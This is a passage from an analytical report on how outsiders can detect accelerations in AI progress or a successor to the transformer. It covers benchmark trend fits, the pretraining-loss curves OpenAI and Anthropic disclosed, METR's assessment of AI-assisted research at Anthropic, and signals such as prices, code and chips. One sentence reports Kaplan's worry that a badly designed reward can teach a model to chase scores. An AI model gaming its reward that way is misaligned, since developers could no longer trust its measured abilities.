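Ho and Berg plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models against their pretraining compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's probable base. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the ratio was about 9. Across three benchmarks, and for a similar pair of Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The training beyond the base model had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

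The result depends heavily on the curve's slope. Suppose the base model scores 50% and the reasoning model 75%, which triples the odds of a right answer. If ten times the compute also triples the odds, the gain is equivalent to 10 times the compute. If the curve is flatter, so that ten times the compute multiplies the odds by only 2.2, the gain is equivalent to about 25 times the compute. Ho and Berg had few models from which to estimate the slope, and they acknowledge that some test questions may have leaked into training data.

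They also measured the combined effect of the extra training and the longer written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much with extended thinking as without it. Ho and Berg compared the two settings and attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. The figure of 10 therefore depends partly on how much users are willing to spend on each answer.

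Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning may have been a larger improvement than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That is plausible if the transformer's gain was a factor of 9.6, as Ho's earlier study estimated, but not if it was 352, as estimated by Gundlach and colleagues, who allow the gain to grow with compute. Ho and Berg estimate a single factor for reasoning and don't test whether its gain also grows with compute.

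OpenAI probably made o1 by training an existing transformer further, so the gain, whatever its exact size, came without a new architecture. When the transformer itself appeared in 2017, it improved most translation records by only about as much as half a year of ordinary progress. Since a new training method clearly changed benchmark results and a new architecture barely did, the presence or absence of a bend in the trend is only weak evidence of whether a successor has arrived.

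### Noise, units and delay

All of these analyses use very few data points. The lines in Epoch's September update are based on 13 reasoning models and 10 others. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised tests, says METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on six points. The points are also unevenly spaced in time. GPT-4's record stood for almost a year, while four models set new records between February and June 2026. Epoch checked whether the spacing affected its results by preparing the data in four ways, including one that fills in a value for every day, and its main conclusions held.

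Changing the ECI's zero point or the size of its units can't create a bend in the trend, but a different assumption about how scores depend on capability could. METR's time horizons, for example, curve upwards when plotted in hours even if they double at a constant rate, but form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch found that a model's ECI score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, so steady progress on the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length, and neither scale is more correct than the other.

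Scores near the top also shift as new test results come in. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by two points in Epoch's data up to December 2025, but trailed it by 0.2 in the data of September 2026. When a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks in a test, the test can barely measure how much further its ability extends. METR had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, and Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent speed-up of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

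*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulates a sudden doubling in the speed of progress to test how quickly such methods could detect it. With a realistic amount of noise, Epoch AI's detector raised an alarm within two to three months. But it also raised one in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. If real accelerations were under way 10% of the time and the detector caught all of them, fewer than one alarm in four would be correct. On the real data, the detector measured the 2024 speed-up at 1.95 times, which is below its threshold of 2, so it would not have raised an alarm.

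In practice the delay has been longer than in the simulations. Epoch's estimate that progress sped up in April 2024 used data up to December 2025. But a direct comparison of two models could show a gain much sooner. On the ECI, o1-preview scored 6.7 points more than the version of GPT-4o released five weeks earlier, about a year's progress at the old rate. Anyone who tested both in September 2024 could see this, though nobody could yet tell whether it was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress.

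The same problem would apply to a future breakthrough. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, extended to mid-November 2026, gives a score of 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record. A new model could be five months ahead of the trend and still fall inside that range.

### Whether the faster pace will last

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, explains the faster growth of METR's time horizons as catch-up. Developers had used little compute for reinforcement learning, then quickly increased it towards the amount they use for pretraining. Once the two are equal, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total compute budget, and progress should return to its old rate. The catch-up would then have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

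*METR Time Horizons* likewise predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. It had not returned by November 2026, when METR estimated the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the rate in the post's title. The catch-up explanation could still be right, since the predicted slowdown has until the end of 2027 to arrive, but it now requires either a longer catch-up than its supporters expected or a second cause.

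### The later speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* proposes such a cause. Anthropic gave METR's researchers about eleven weeks of access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

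METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster progress, and attributed most of it to the help that Anthropic's researchers get from AI. Infobae gives the share as about 80%, which METR called very uncertain. METR also cautioned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

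The blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival reading in November 2026 by splitting the trend by laboratory. In that breakdown, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. The public scores in Epoch AI's September data give a similar picture if one follows each company's main series of models and divides the gain by the time between releases:

| Models compared | Period | ECI points a year |
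|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI: o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to July 2026 | 12.0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1 | February 2024 to August 2025 | 12.5 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 5 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 17.7 |

OpenAI's models gained 13.6 points in the four months between GPT-4o and o1, then improved at a steady pace. Anthropic's models had no comparable jump in 2024 but began improving faster a year later. If better AI assistants were the main cause of Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI should have sped up at about the same time, since its staff also delegate a lot of work to agents. Separate changes of method at the two companies, made at different times, would fit this pattern better.

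The pattern is fragile, though. OpenAI also sells Pro versions, which spend more compute on each answer, and its rate from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro was 21 points a year. With those models included, OpenAI sped up a second time, at about the same time as Anthropic. The data also end before GPT-6 Astra. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), thezvi grants that the public models alone could support a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they raise the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

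Anthropic's explanation has also changed. When Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend earlier in 2026, the company attributed the gain to human efforts, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. Both accounts could be true of different months, but then the share due to AI must have risen very quickly. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

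An overall trend can speed up even when no company changes pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, then to an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A capability record can speed up in the same way if a faster-improving company overtakes the leader.

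Given a year or so of data, benchmark trends can therefore show that something changed, but not what it was. METR's explanation would not identify the change even if it is right, because it concerns who did the research, and AI assistants could have helped to find a better architecture, better data or a better training method. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a road map".

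## Pretraining loss as an earlier signal

Developers get benchmark scores only after finishing a model, and the scores reflect the combined effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the software around the model. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage, and a laboratory knows it sooner. Leading developers kept their loss figures secret until November 2026, when OpenAI published its loss curve. Anthropic published its own twelve days later.

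### Why loss can move first

A developer can follow the loss during a training run, weeks or months before post-training turns the base model into a product. Loss also registers small improvements that leave a benchmark score unchanged. Suppose a task takes 50 correct tokens in a row, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss on those tokens | Chance of completing the task |
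|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 8% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 61% |

By the time the model completes 8% of such tasks, the loss has already fallen about four-fifths of the way from 0.22 to 0.01. Someone who watched only the task score would have seen almost no improvement until then.

Real tasks are less strict, since a model can phrase an answer in different ways or correct a mistake. But Du et al. (2024) found a similar pattern when they tested language models on 12 datasets. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, which was the same for all of those tasks. Their scores on the other tasks were already rising before that point. Loss predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training data.

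Loss also stays useful longer than most benchmarks. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had little left to measure by the time of GPT-4, but a model can nearly always get a little better at predicting unseen text.

### OpenAI's 13 models

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published Pachocki's essay, which includes the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. The company measures them all on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

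GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means it gave the right token a typical probability of 37% (the geometric mean, e^(−0.99)). GPT-4, at about 0.91, gave it 40%, and a model at 0.76 would give it 47%. These small differences accumulate over a text. A model at 0.76 would assign a given 1,000-token file a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high as a model at 0.91 would.

Pachocki calls such models compressors, because a program can use good predictions to store a text in less space. The bits needed per token equal the loss divided by ln 2, so a loss of 0.91 means 1.31 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 means 1.10.

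In Pachocki's account, new abilities appeared as the loss fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and he says that groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He also stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, so a falling loss can be an early sign of new abilities but doesn't show which ones to expect.

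thezvi accepts this history but doubts that it establishes a cause. Nearly everything about the models was improving over the same years, including their post-training, so the mathematical results would have coincided with a lower loss even if the loss contributed only part of the gain.

Two days after the disclosure, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The difference matters to anyone who expects new abilities at particular levels of loss, because going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

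But the old rate averages two very different periods. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out at most 15 months apart, and the loss fell by about 0.08 between them, a rate of at least 0.064 a year. Over the next 23 months, OpenAI's lowest loss fell by only about 0.018 a year, reaching 0.876 with GPT-4.5. The smaller models that the company mostly used in that period hardly improved. The loss therefore fell quickly, then slowly, then quickly again, and some of the sevenfold acceleration comes from comparing 2026 with an unusually slow period.

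The date of the bend is also uncertain because there are so few models. As with the benchmark trends, fitting two connected lines would also make a sudden drop look like a steeper slope.

### What a plot against time leaves out

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, but asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be more useful.

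Suppose three laboratories each trained a model in January with 10²⁵ operations, using a method whose loss follows

L = 0.5 + 0.4 × (C / 10²⁵)^(−0.1).

All three models had a loss of 0.90. By November each laboratory has a model with a loss of 0.78, but they got there in different ways:

| What the laboratory changed | Loss in January and November | Compute of the November model | Loss of a test run with 3.5 × 10²³ operations |
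|---|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of compute | 0.90 and 0.78 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.06 |
| Method, with a fixed tenfold saving | 0.90 and 0.78 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.94 |
| Method, with an exponent of 0.125 | 0.90 and 0.78 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.00 |

The three laboratories are indistinguishable on a plot of loss against date, but on a plot of loss against compute, the result from the laboratory that only bought more compute stays on the old curve. The other two results fall well below it, since the old method would have reduced loss only to 0.85 with 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

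The small test run then distinguishes the two new methods, of which only the steeper exponent would count as a breakthrough. The fixed saving is a factor of 10 at both sizes. The steeper exponent saves a factor of about 3 in the small run and 10 in the large one, and it would save a factor of about 32 with another hundredfold increase in compute.

Without compute figures, nobody can estimate even roughly how much of a fall in loss more compute could explain, because the answer depends on the loss floor. In the example, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.78 through compute alone takes 35 times as much compute. With the same exponent, it would take four times as much if the floor were 0, and about 9,500 times as much if the floor were 0.7.

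According to Mint, Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't know the lowest loss a model could reach on its test code. He expects the curve to flatten as models approach that floor, even though each small drop in loss will then reflect a larger gain in ability. A slowdown would therefore be as hard to interpret as the acceleration.

On a plot of loss against compute, better data, a better optimizer or a better architecture can each move a point below the old curve. Telling their effects apart requires experiments that change one at a time.

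### Delayed research or a new architecture

In a footnote in the essay, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, gives a more detailed version, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its compute kept growing. Around March 2026, close to METR's bend, the company finished a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI then used its spare compute for several larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large run of three to four months.

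gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and considers it a mistake that METR's report left it out. Rough arithmetic supports it. At the new rate, the loss would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November. Two years of progress at the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have brought a fall of at least 0.13, so a backlog of that size could account for the whole change. Two years at the slow rate that followed GPT-4 would account for only about a third of it.

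GPT-4.5 is further evidence for the backlog. It was larger than OpenAI's other models of the time and reached 0.876 in February 2025, a year before the bend. A company willing to pay for a lower loss could evidently get one by then.

To test this account, outsiders would need to know each base model's training compute and when each new method first worked in a small run. If gw is right, most of the methods will date from 2024 and 2025. The steep fall in loss should also end once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare compute. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year through 2027 while compute grew only at its usual pace, a backlog could no longer fully explain the fall.

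A new architecture could also have produced the bend, and OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its designs to rule this out. The best public hint is a report in the newsletter Latent Space that GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers more than once. But GPT-6 Astra came out months after February, so this looping can explain the start of the faster fall only if earlier models used it too.

The decisive data would come from small runs in which OpenAI trained its 2025 and 2026 designs on the same text at several levels of compute. It could then publish the fitted exponents and the loss at each token position. When researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM this way, the transformer's lead grew with compute and came mostly from later tokens. A similar result would be strong evidence of a successor, while a constant ratio between the two designs would mean incremental progress, however large.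 OpenAI could publish the ratio at two scales without describing the newer design, although competitors would still learn how large an improvement was possible.

### AI-assisted research and METR's view of Anthropic

If AI systems were doing much of the research, loss could fall faster without any single important invention. OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and Pachocki's forecast that pretraining advances will surge from 2027 depends on that contribution growing.

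The timing makes AI help a weak explanation for the start of the bend. A base model that appears in February has been in training for months, and its developers chose the method before that. Even in March 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only about a quarter of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. AI help is a more plausible cause of the gains later in the year.

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from another company, Anthropic. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it gave METR access to its internal records on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each, along with its forecasts for future models. According to thezvi's summary, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times,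 probably mostly because of AI help. METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a list of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about how much of the speed-up AI caused, which is the most important point.

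The public evidence also fits another reading fairly well. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of capability scores in several ways, one of which shows a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump alone. On this reading, AI help would explain the moderately steeper slope, while the jump could have come from building a larger kind of model.

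METR's twofold figure and OpenAI's sevenfold figure measure different things. METR measured the ability of Anthropic's finished models, which includes the effects of reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's figure is about how well base models predict code.

Regular reports from inside the companies would help test the AI-assisted explanation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing what share of the company's research AI does and how the company divides its compute, and gives a first snapshot of both. If AI help is the cause, loss at a given level of compute should start falling faster about one training run after AI's share of the research rises. AI's share and the pace of improvement could still rise together for other reasons. A laboratory could get a clearer answer by having some pretraining teams work without the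 newest agents for six months and comparing how much compute each team's improvements saved.

### Data, tokenizers and the test set

Better training data could have lowered the loss with no change to the network. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, data contributed more to compute efficiency than model changes did. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous decisions that still bring gains. OpenAI's curve may also exaggerate the benefit of new data, because a model does best on test text that resembles its training text. A developer that adds more code to the mix will get a lower loss on code, even if the model doesn't improve at anything else.

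Losses on other kinds of text would show how much a changed data mix contributed to the February bend in OpenAI's loss on code. If its loss on novels, medical papers and Finnish newspapers bent as sharply that month, the mix would be an unlikely cause. OpenAI could also train its old design on the new data and its new design on the old data, as Patel and Han did with public recipes.

The data explanation doesn't exclude AI help. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that automated researchers could find many of the kinds of data improvements made in the past just by trying variations and measuring the results.

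The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, causes a more technical problem. OpenAI switched from one called cl100k to one called o200k with GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the curve may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to cut a text into fewer and longer pieces, and each longer piece is harder to predict. Loss per token can then stay level while the model gets better at predicting the text as a whole. A fairer measure is

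bits per byte = loss × number of tokens / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens and the model has a loss of 0.91, which gives 0.394 bits per byte. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 280 tokens and the next model has a loss of 0.904, the result is 0.365 bits per byte. The loss has improved by less than 1%, but the compression has improved by 7%.

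If OpenAI didn't correct for the tokenizer switch, it may have hidden some progress around GPT-4o, making the slow years look slower than they were and the bend look sharper. The switch can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Publishing bits per byte for all 13 models would resolve the question.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the wider possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small set makes the exact values less reliable, but it is less likely to create a bend, because every model predicts the same files and an unusually easy file lowers every model's loss.

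Leakage would be more serious. Later models' training data could have included passages similar to the test code, for instance in code that OpenAI's staff wrote afterwards and reused elsewhere. Those models' predictions on the test would then rely partly on memorization.

Leakage is somewhat less likely because a developer outside OpenAI has reached a similar loss. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on the same test set with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But this is only one model, and Microsoft works closely with OpenAI. A better check would be to run all 13 models on code written after the newest of them finished training. If leakage caused the bend, most of the bend would disappear on the new code.

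### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to basing limits on it mainly because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss.

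OpenAI's models illustrate the point well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

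The table also contains some support for Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the training that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to be informative when the later stages of training are similar.

Even then, it doesn't reliably convert a fall in loss into index points. If a fall of 0.028 always added 10 points, OpenAI's progress from a loss of about 0.90 to about 0.82 by July 2026 would have added nearly 30. On the public version of the index, the company's main models gained only about 11 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Post-training may not yet have made full use of the better base models, or the benchmarks may measure the improvements poorly. A lower loss on company code may also improve general ability less than Pachocki thinks.

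Kaplan also says that a loss target is easy to game, and that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that developers could use the wait imposed by such a limit to look for better training methods. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models and outside auditors stationed in the laboratories.

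Kaplan's remarks on compute matter more to the question of architecture than his objections to the limit. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and he says public estimates of their compute have usually been too high. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

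Similarly, a METR employee who goes by Tenobrus wrote in a personal capacity that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently (quoted by thezvi).

These statements weaken the idea that recent progress comes mostly from larger training runs, at least at Anthropic. They also mean that outsiders can't fix OpenAI's plot by using their own compute estimates. If an estimate is ten times too high, a model far below the old curve will appear to be on or near it, and a real improvement in method will look like the effect of more compute.

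But "algorithmic progress" covers better data and reinforcement learning as well as new architectures. The transformer's lead over older designs also grows with compute, so part of the progress may come from using the transformer, an old invention, at larger scale. Kaplan doesn't say how much each contributed.

Pretraining loss might also fail to reveal a successor. A network that kept learning during months of work might predict a fixed snapshot of code no better than a transformer does, because the test includes nothing to learn from over time. LeCun's JEPA doesn't assign probabilities to tokens, so it has no log-perplexity to compare. For designs like these, a laboratory would have to measure how quickly errors fall as the system gains experience, and compare that rate with a transformer's, given the same experience and compute.

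## Signs visible from outside the laboratories

A laboratory that doesn't publish its model's design or training loss still sells access to its models, buys chips and loses staff to competitors. If it releases a model's weights, its engineers usually also add code to public software. A successor to the transformer would affect several of these activities, so an outsider might notice it before any announcement. But cheaper chips, hybrid architectures and ordinary business decisions affect them too.

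### Cost and speed on long texts

Attention makes computation grow faster than prompt length, because the work of comparing positions grows with the square of that length. For a model as wide as Llama-3-70B, the comparisons take as much computation as the rest of the network at about 98,000 tokens, so the work of reading n tokens is roughly proportional to n × (1 + n/98,000). The n/98,000 term is a quarter as large in a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers, and it disappears in a model without attention.

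| Design | Work for 100,000 tokens, relative to 10,000 | Work for a million tokens, relative to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 18 times | about 1,000 times |
| Attention in a quarter of layers | 12 times | about 350 times |
| Fixed-size state only | 10 times | 100 times |

At 100,000 tokens, the hybrid is hard to tell from a design without attention. The difference becomes clear only near a million.

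An outsider can estimate this curve by sending a closed model longer and longer prompts, asking for a one-word answer and timing the first token. Each prompt needs a different beginning, or the provider may reuse stored work. Reasoning before the answer can also add to the measured time. The newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* lists 108 seconds to the first token for Claude Fable 5, whose reasoning is always on, and much of that wait is probably thinking time. A provider can also assign more chips to long prompts, which makes the measured time grow more slowly with prompt length without reducing the computation.

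Two known models would have caused false alarms. The time Subquadratic's attention takes grows almost linearly with text length, but it still looks up stored tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next runs more than ten times faster on texts over 32,000 tokens, according to *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*, but a quarter of its layers use attention.

The curve is more useful for ruling out a successor than for confirming one. By the formula above, going from 500,000 to a million tokens multiplies a full transformer's work by about 3.7. If a closed model's waiting time grew that steeply, the model would almost certainly still be comparing every pair of positions.

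### Prices and context limits

Prices are easier to observe than computation but depend on much besides the model's design. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it charged twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000 tokens. The computation that attention requires rises smoothly with prompt length, so the step at 200,000 was a commercial choice.

Outsiders also use prices to guess a model's size. Todd noted that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. *Over eight months of progress in two* also quoted leaked information that pointed to a new, larger class of model. But Fable 5, released later, cost about half as much as the Mythos preview and had better results. Anthropic might have built a smaller model, used better chips or accepted a lower profit margin. It has not published the models'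 sizes, so outsiders can't check Todd's guess.

Kaplan disclosed that outsiders usually overestimated the compute used to train Claude. But a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the corrected figure of under 10²⁶ operations covers only "most" of the year's models, and that Mythos and Fable may have used more.

A sudden jump in the context limit is similarly ambiguous, because it can happen without a successor to the transformer. Google raised the limit from 32,000 tokens in Gemini 1.0 to a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and the Gemini 1.5 technical report described the new model as a mixture-of-experts transformer.

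### Code and configuration files

Public inference software for open-weight models, such as vLLM and SGLang, gives more specific evidence because it needs code for each new kind of layer. Developers often submit that code before a model is released so that people can use the model on the first day. The code has to specify what the model stores as it processes its input, which is the main difference between attention and a recurrent state.

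*Qwen3-Next Unveiled*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, described Qwen3-Next while it was still "upcoming", using a proposed change to Hugging Face's public model library. The code named both gated attention and Gated DeltaNet, so readers learned the design correctly, though not long before the release. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives 10 September 2025 as the date the model was added, and vLLM (2025) announced support for the released model the next day.

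The release of Qwen3-Next gave more notice, because Alibaba used the same mixture of layers in Qwen3.5 five months later. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes an open model from August 2026 as a similar preview of Qwen4. The model keeps Gated DeltaNet and pairs it with sparse attention, so Qwen4 will probably be a hybrid too. When a laboratory releases a model's weights, the configuration file typically lists the type of each layer, which shows whether the model is a hybrid.

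Code can also show that a successor is not about to arrive. In January 2026, developers noticed an unknown "MODEL1" in FlashMLA, DeepSeek's public software for computing attention. *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reports 28 mentions of the name. *Inside DeepSeek’s FlashMLA Update* (PaperAgent) describes a tighter layout for stored keys and values and an extra cache. DeepSeek was evidently preparing another model that uses attention.

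TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) relays reports that DeepSeek V4 would arrive in mid-February. It also mentions speculation about two techniques from recent DeepSeek papers, a new kind of connection between layers and a memory module called Engram. The code, an update to attention software, could not confirm the date or the techniques.

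Closed laboratories serve their models with private software, so this evidence is missing for the models at the frontier.

### Chips, staff moves and silence

A model with a fixed-size state would not need to store hundreds of gigabytes of keys and values for a long text, so its developer could buy less memory for the same amount of computation. Public figures are not detailed enough to show such a change. Shipments of the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Both figures measure how much companies buy, and the same chips can run a transformer or a rival architecture.

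Better hardware can also be mistaken for a better model design. In Epoch AI's data, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agentic work, with no change to the models.

Gaps between model releases are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's securities filing of 26 October 2026 disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the delay. Without the filing, they could easily have mistaken a later gap for a switch to a new architecture.

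Staff moves mostly show what researchers believe. The departures of LeCun, Jones, Sutskever and Tworek, for instance, were not evidence that a working successor existed. Other people leave for unrelated reasons. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety. Departures can also come too late to be an early sign of a breakthrough, since most of the transformer's eight inventors left Google in 2021 or later, at least four years after publishing the design.

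A laboratory that stops publishing on a subject may have found something valuable, but silence has been a poor sign of a new architecture. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety, but confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the details the company keeps private for commercial reasons. Anthropic also gave safety as a reason for hiding what is speeding up its AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Commercial and safety concerns are equally reasons to hide better data, a new training method or a successor to the transformer.

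### The Q* reports

The best-known early report of a real advance came in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) cited two anonymous sources who said that staff had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. According to the report, a project called Q* could solve grade-school mathematics problems, and some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough.

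The evidence was thin. Reuters, which published the story, had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery Q-Star* reports that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, connected Q* with a remark Altman made the day before his dismissal. Altman said he had recently been in the room as OpenAI pushed back the "veil of ignorance", which could have referred to many things.

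OpenAI released o1-preview almost ten months later. Reuters had reported in July 2024 that the company was developing reasoning technology called Strawberry, formerly Q*, and other press reports said Strawberry was o1. If those reports were right, the November story gave outsiders months of warning of one of the most important advances since the transformer.

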